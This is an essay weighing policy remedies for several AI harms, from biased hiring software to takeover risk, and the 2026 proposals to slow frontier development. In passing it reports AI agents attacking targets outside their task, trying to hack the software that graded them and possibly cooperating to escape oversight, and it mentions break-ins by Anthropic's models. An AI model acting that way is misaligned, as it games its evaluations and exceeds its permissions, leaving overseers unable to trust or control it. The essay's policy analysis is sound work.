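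The fourth effect has less support. Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content while vetoing the one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. Some legislators were also wary of being distracted. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a warning from the British House of Lords that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

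The second premise assumes that attention to one harm comes at the expense of another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that this is generally false, and interest in one of AI's dangers can indeed lead to interest in others. But *Examining Popular Arguments* accepts that some tradeoffs are real. Removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover, so a team with time for only one project has to choose.

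The paper concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown. This is evidence against critics who say attention has fallen, but not against those who think it would have grown faster without the extinction warnings.

### Money and laws

Few comparable figures exist on research funding by type of harm. Funders continued to support work on present harms after the 2023 statement. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group had been $570,000 over five years, about a quarter as much per year. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. These commitments are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but they came too early to show where money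 went between 2024 and 2026.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue that extinction warnings have influenced policy. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. They also note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning in a speech, and that the Center helped draft SB 1047. But the European Union's AI Act still covered hiring and credit scoring, and SB 1047 never became law. The review examines the papers' assumptions and doesn't measure what legislators neglected because of extinction warnings.

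Where rules on present harms have stalled, officials have given reasons other than the risk of extinction. The European Commission wanted to delay its rules for high-risk systems until technical standards and guidance were available, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). In May 2026, Illinois proposed requiring employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring and which product they use. The state then postponed the public hearing to work with other agencies, Faegre Drinker (2026) reports.

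Official reasons may not be the real ones, but lobbying is a more obvious explanation than fear of extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* describes a political fund set up by Silicon Valley executives and investors. In November 2025, the consumer group Public Citizen put political spending by big technology companies at $1.1 billion and said it was fuelling attacks on state AI laws.

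There is better evidence of distraction inside particular organisations. One example is the decision to drop bias from the *International AI Safety Report*. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, sees a similar choice at Anthropic. She says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company's safety policy has always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from existing AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Such a choice would matter more at Anthropic than in the report, because other experts can cover bias but only Anthropic can fix Claude.

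### Three camps and their assumptions

The dispute also involves accelerationists, who reject both kinds of warning and want AI to develop as fast as possible. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of the three camps. The text on existential risk is *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The accelerationist text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the investor Marc Andreessen. The text on present harms is the *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded.

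| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Extinction, unless people stop or strictly control AI development | Abundance through constant growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and AI developers don't take the danger seriously | Entrepreneurs create progress and regulators obstruct it | Communities share power, and companies answer to the people they affect |
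| Science and technology | May escape human control | Can solve any material problem | Political, and sometimes better left unbuilt |
| Who can change the course of events | Governments acting together | Free markets | Organised communities |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as settled unless people adopt one remedy, which narrows the choices regulators consider. They recommend a more pragmatic approach in which officials record the harm AI actually does, try out rules on a small scale, revise them, and give injured people a way to complain and get redress.

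This would suit biased hiring software, whose mistakes are frequent and often correctable, much better than sudden catastrophe. Oldenburg and Papyshev want regulators to treat catastrophe scenarios as hypotheses. They point to nuclear safety, where American regulators learn from accidents and also model rare ones. They acknowledge that an AI takeover, unlike past nuclear accidents, might leave no one able to learn from it.

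Their charge of determinism also goes too far. MIRI warns about what will happen unless people act, and it calls for an international agreement because it thinks governments can still choose. One text can't represent a whole camp, but the comparison does show that MIRI and DAIR would both stop companies from building some systems, while Andreessen objects to regulation whether it is meant to prevent extinction or present harms. People who want audits of hiring software probably have more to fear from his camp than from MIRI's.

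### Do the warnings serve AI companies?

Skeptics have long suspected that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety. WSVN's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he denied that the fears he described were a "marketing stunt". Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed with him. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

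That is good evidence that many of the people giving these warnings believe them. But a sincere warning can still be profitable. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research company PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading companies were using safety to build a "moat" against smaller competitors.

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump, makes a similar accusation. In the autumn he dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". According to Axios, he then called Dario Amodei's November proposal for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Anthropic could afford expensive safety tests more easily than a start-up could, but a law can exempt small companies. The strictest duties in SB 53, a California law that Amodei supported, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual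 revenue.

Amodei's earlier requests were modest. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticises him for wanting to start with transparency laws when he expected powerful AI within a year or two. Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's AI testing centre, noted in September that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that centre and wanted to choose their own evaluators.

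Sacks's accusation is also hard to reconcile with the distraction argument, because he fears that the warnings will bring too much regulation, while *Nature*'s editors feared they would weaken it. He is also not a neutral judge. 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke* says that many critics of the industry would agree that its "fear-mongering" is self-serving, but finds the charge less compelling from Sacks and Elon Musk, who have their own influence over regulation.

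On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called the firm "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the Center's extinction statement three years earlier. According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". One signatory, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, urged investors to think twice.

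Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that supporters of faster AI development also signed. The Center alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken bills in California and New York.

People who mainly wanted to help AI companies would not have done this. But the episode also gives the critics some support. In its stock market filing, Anthropic promoted to investors a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, a process it described elsewhere as dangerous. The share sale still raised $81.3 billion.

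The warnings have also created legal risks. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* reports that the nonprofits rely partly on the companies' own statements, and Amodei has said there is a one in four chance that things go "really, really badly". If the court grants the order, the warnings will have done the companies far more harm than good.

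The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. They blame the companies' products for this, not people who talk about extinction, so their claim is not direct evidence that such talk distracts from present harms. They also have a legal reason to say they diverted resources, because private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property.

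Other lawsuits use evidence of present harm to support demands for protection against future harm. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* describes cases in which eight states allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and a court order to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

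Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told the Associated Press that AI companies' warnings of extinction could "dissipate and redirect" the political will to restrain AI, because people may feel that the companies are already dealing with the problem. If he is right, the warnings may harm campaigns against building superintelligence more than campaigns against biased software.

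## Which remedies help against several harms, and which conflict?

Outside testing and slower development could each help against four of the five harms. Most other remedies help against one or two and either have no effect on the rest or make them worse. In the table, an asterisk marks an entry supported by some evidence from a study, an experiment or a real incident. The other entries rest on argument. *Open-weight models* are those that anyone can download and run. Cooperation between AI systems means arrangements, such as surrogate goals, that keep them from carrying out threats.

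| Remedy | Unfair treatment | Unemployment | Gradual loss of control | Sudden catastrophe | Mass suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Helps: corrects bad proxies* | May worsen: reliable AI replaces more people | Helps: fewer systems pursue the wrong target | Helps: removes the motive for a takeover | Helps: less accidental cruelty, barring a near miss |
| Outside testing | Helps: reveals unequal treatment* | Neutral: creates few jobs | Helps: gives people an independent check | Helps: exposes weak safety claims* | Helps: may reveal cruel traits |
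| Slower development | Neutral: biased software stays in use | Helps: workers have time to adjust | Helps: institutions have time to adapt | Helps: researchers have more time, if reckless developers slow down too | Helps: more time to learn whether AI can suffer |
| Limits on open-weight models | May worsen: fewer outsiders can examine models | May worsen: less competition, so customers gain less | May worsen: fewer people hold power | Helps: fewer people can remove safeguards* | Neutral: fewer cruel users, but stronger rulers |
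| Liability | Helps: rejected applicants can sue | Neutral: replacing a worker is usually legal | Neutral: often no single culprit | Helps: makes carelessness expensive, up to a point | Neutral: digital minds cannot sue |
| Bias audits | Helps: lead to better targets* | Neutral: change who gets a job, not how many do | Helps: catch some misleading targets | Neutral: look for a different fault | Neutral: cover only people |
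| Income support | Neutral: leaves the decision unchanged | Helps: replaces lost pay* | May worsen: people depend on the state | Neutral: does not change the AI | Neutral: does not change the AI |
| Cooperation between AI systems | Neutral: hiring software rarely bargains | May worsen: teams of agents can replace teams of people | May worsen: AI systems could settle matters without people | May worsen: agents can join forces against people* | Helps: fewer threats end in suffering |

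Only seven of the 40 entries have evidence behind them, and three of those rely on one study of the hospital algorithm that predicted cost. The evidence is also narrower than the claims in the entries. For example, an outside review by METR found errors in Anthropic's reasoning, but nobody has seen such a review prevent a catastrophe.

Cooperation between AI systems could prevent a disaster by helping rival systems reach a bargain, but it could also contribute to one by helping systems escape oversight. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task in the summer of 2026. The agents also tried to hack the software that graded them, and some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. These agents already shared a goal, so the incident is weak evidence about whether rival systems could reach a bargain. But developers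 who train AI systems to cooperate would have to check that the systems don't also cooperate to escape oversight.

### Where remedies conflict

Keeping the most powerful models inside a few firms may lower the risk of sudden catastrophe, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) says that the best open-weight models are about 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, and that people have used powerful ones in many cases of misuse. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of a fatal failure, cutting the number of developers from six to two lowers the chance of at least one failure from 47% to 19%.

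But everyone else would then depend on those two. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned in November that power was moving from states to a small number of companies and people. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency. That would protect Barbados from a dangerous model, but not from a supplier that withdrew a useful one. Fortune (2026) reports that American export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks in the summer of 2026. A country that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it.

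Researchers could reduce this conflict by making open models safer. Casper and Mindermann recommend filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data and testing, before a model's release, whether people can retrain it to do harm. A developer could also delay a release until defenders had prepared for it. None of these measures is fully reliable, but they would give more people access than a permanent ban would.

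Alignment can conflict with employment, since an AI that obeys its owner perfectly doesn't help the worker it replaces. Suppose ten clerks answer a firm's letters. The firm buys an AI that drafts every answer, but a clerk has to check each draft, which takes a third as long as writing one. If the number of letters stays the same, the firm still needs three or four clerks. Once the AI is reliable enough that the firm checks only one draft in ten, checking takes about a third of one clerk's time.

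Casper and Mindermann say that concerns about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to adopting AI agents. The safety research they recommend would therefore remove something that slows job losses, so better alignment makes help for displaced workers more urgent. That is still a poor reason to keep AI unreliable, because its mistakes harm people too.

Income support can replace a worker's wages without replacing their bargaining power. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would use money from the AI industry to fund job training, paid work that leads to a credential, and a stronger safety net, according to supporters quoted by his office (*Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). The union leaders among them also praise it for giving workers a say. This could help people influence how their employers introduce AI while those employers still need them, but it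 would do less for someone whose labour nobody needs.

Paying for income support this way also conflicts with slowing AI development. If a government relies on AI companies' profits to support millions of people, slowing those companies reduces the money available. The government could avoid this by taxing other income as well, or by building up a fund while profits are high.

Delaying AI lowers some risks but also postpones its benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. He thinks proposals to pause AI development in 2023 made little sense, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks models are capable enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the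 risk.

A well-designed delay could slow AI development only a little when progress is slow and more when it is fast. Amodei has proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. If a round of improvement takes 12 months, the wait makes it about 16% to 25% longer. If AI has cut a round to two weeks, the wait lengthens it to between 11 and 15 weeks. Even if better models shortened the rounds further, a 60-day wait would limit developers to about six rounds a year.

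The wait alone would not stop doctors from using the new model, but they would get its successor later. Like a full halt, it would work only if other developers joined in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this is difficult because, although the leading companies increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, none can slow down alone without falling behind.

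### Testing, incident reports and liability

Outside testing and incident reporting work best together. Testers look for faults before anyone is harmed, and other people can learn from incident reports about the faults testers missed. Testing and reporting both matter for biased software and dangerous models, although the tests differ. Someone who is good at checking whether a model can hack a power station may know nothing about hiring. But both kinds of tester need the law to give them access to the system, protect them from retaliation and let them publish what they find.

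Incident reports would also help with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Reports of small failures provide evidence before a large one occurs. Guterres wants countries to share information about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

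A reporting deadline helps only if someone notices the incident. A bill in Utah would have required large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Anthropic took seven months to discover one of the four break-ins by its models, so most of the delay in reporting it came before the company knew there was anything to report. Developers would also have to search their records regularly.

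The Utah bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July, would require audits of developers and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". As introduced, it would also stop states from imposing their own audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. A later outline from one of its sponsors would let more protective state laws stand.

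Companies can also weaken these remedies while appearing to comply. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi warns that a company could easily game a required risk report, and that evaluators inside AI companies have not received the full employee-like access they were promised. The access problem may be easier to solve, because it is much easier for a law to specify which records an evaluator must see than what an honest report looks like.

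Legal responsibility is the other remedy that covers several harms. A developer that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to prevent it, whether the victim is a rejected applicant or a bank that an AI agent has hacked. Mottley thinks an AI company should have to pay for such a hack. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* argued in 2025 that existing liability law would probably serve people well for the next few years, alongside new duties to publish safety plans.

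The argument for liability is more convincing for moderate harms than for very large ones, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue if an AI killed everyone. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, so spending up to that much to remove the risk would be worthwhile for society. But the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected bill is at most $10 billion, and it has a financial reason to spend only up to that amount.

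The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* concludes from the same problem that governments need licensing and independent safety tests before a model is deployed, as well as liability and financial guarantees. Amodei also wants both regulation and liability, and says that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a careless company from a lawsuit. Combining the two makes sense because regulators can act before an irreversible harm, while courts can compensate people for harms that regulators failed to foresee.

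The main obstacle to remedying unfair treatment is proof. Most companies could pay for the damage, but job applicants rarely know how a program scored them. Outside tests could give applicants evidence, which they can't get from Workday's own tests as long as attorney-client privilege protects them.

### What the proposals of 2026 cover

Five prominent proposals from the second half of 2026 concentrate on the most advanced models. The first, "Pacing the Frontier", is a letter that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed by the end of July. In the text that thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They want a slowdown to be possible later but are not asking for one now.

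These tools would mainly address sudden catastrophe, though more time could also help institutions keep control. The request does not cover biased decisions, support for displaced workers or digital suffering, but slower progress might help workers indirectly.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and outlines a law. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. As Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains, his five principles are:

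- risk assessments before a company trains a new frontier model, uses it internally or releases it, with serious incidents made public
- tests and audits by the government or approved outsiders, with power to block training or use as well as release
- independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees
- a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to improve its successor
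- safety standards that depend on a model's capabilities, with power to stop models that fall short

The principles address sudden catastrophe and the use of AI for attacks. They also cover internal use, which a power to block only releases would not. The wait would help people stay involved in AI development, which could slow one form of gradual loss of control. None of the five deals with biased decisions, lost jobs or digital suffering, although Amodei's September essay lists "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI.

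Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January and is testing a 14-day version of the wait. These steps make the proposal more credible, but they don't bind anyone else. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down isn't enough and wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

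The Paris Call, published in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), addresses similar dangers through voluntary promises. Nine national leaders and nine companies signed it on 9 November. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. The signatories promise common methods for evaluating models, ways to shut them down, alerts about serious incidents and protected channels for whistleblowers. These promises mainly address cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, misalignment and loss of control.

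The Call also recognises a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. It contains no measures on discrimination, unemployment or the suffering of digital minds. Developers can meet its commitments while doing very little, since they agree to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a complaint from the French group CeSIA that the Call is too weak.

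Guterres describes the widest range of harms. In a July speech, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he warned that AI could transform work, sway elections and alter the balance of security. In November he added concerns about autonomous weapons, false information, inequality and the power of a few companies. He asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year.

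The framework is narrower than his speeches. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency, independent oversight and help for countries that lack the means to carry these out. It could reduce some unfair treatment. AI models often perform worse and less safely in African languages and Caribbean creoles, and local tests could reveal this. But the outline has no plan to replace lost wages, and its aims don't include addressing digital suffering.

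The Singapore Consensus, from July, instead sets out priorities for technical research agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann stress that it is "not a policy document". The priorities include cyberattacks, biological weapons, open-weight models, child safety, mental health and AI systems that resist oversight. The executive summary lists none on biased hiring, lost jobs or digital suffering. The Singapore Consensus also concedes that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, so better research will not help much unless companies have a reason to use it.

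All five proposals can help against sudden catastrophe, while unfair treatment and unemployment are mostly left to national law. This division is partly justified, because a country can support its displaced workers or prohibit biased hiring without foreign help but can't protect itself from a dangerous model trained abroad. The same reasoning doesn't justify leaving out mass suffering, since AI systems could spread across borders as easily as the danger of a takeover. The proposals probably omit it because people doubt whether AI can suffer and because any victims couldn't lobby.

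### Several harms or one?

One reason to fund a portfolio of remedies is that nobody knows which harm will be worst, and a remedy for one may fail. Another is that the first money spent on a neglected problem often achieves more than later money. Suppose two harms each have an expected loss of 100 units, and the first million dollars spent on either one prevents 10 units of loss while the second million prevents 5. Spending a million on each harm then prevents 20 units, while spending both millions on one prevents 15.

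By the same calculation, spending all the money on one harm is sometimes better. If one harm has an expected loss of 300 units and the other 100, spending everything on the larger harm prevents 45 units and splitting the money prevents 40. With these returns, a donor prevents more loss by putting both millions into the larger harm whenever its expected loss is more than twice the other's.

Some remedies also achieve little until they are nearly complete. Inspectors who monitor half of the world's advanced chips may drive reckless developers to the other half. A campaign for such monitoring could therefore need most of a donor's money, and a divided effort might accomplish nothing. Concentrating on one harm also lets people develop expertise. But these advantages depend on choosing the right harm, and experts disagree most about the expected losses from each one.

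A society can work on several harms at once even if each organisation focuses on one. One group can test hiring software while another studies deception in advanced models, and neither has to master the other's work. Legislators have less freedom to specialise, because they answer to job applicants and displaced workers as well as to people who fear extinction. They also have to deal with conflicts between remedies. Legislators who restrict open-weight models should also limit what the remaining companies can do with their power. If they replace wages with public payments, they should give recipients a share of ownership that a later government can't easily take away.
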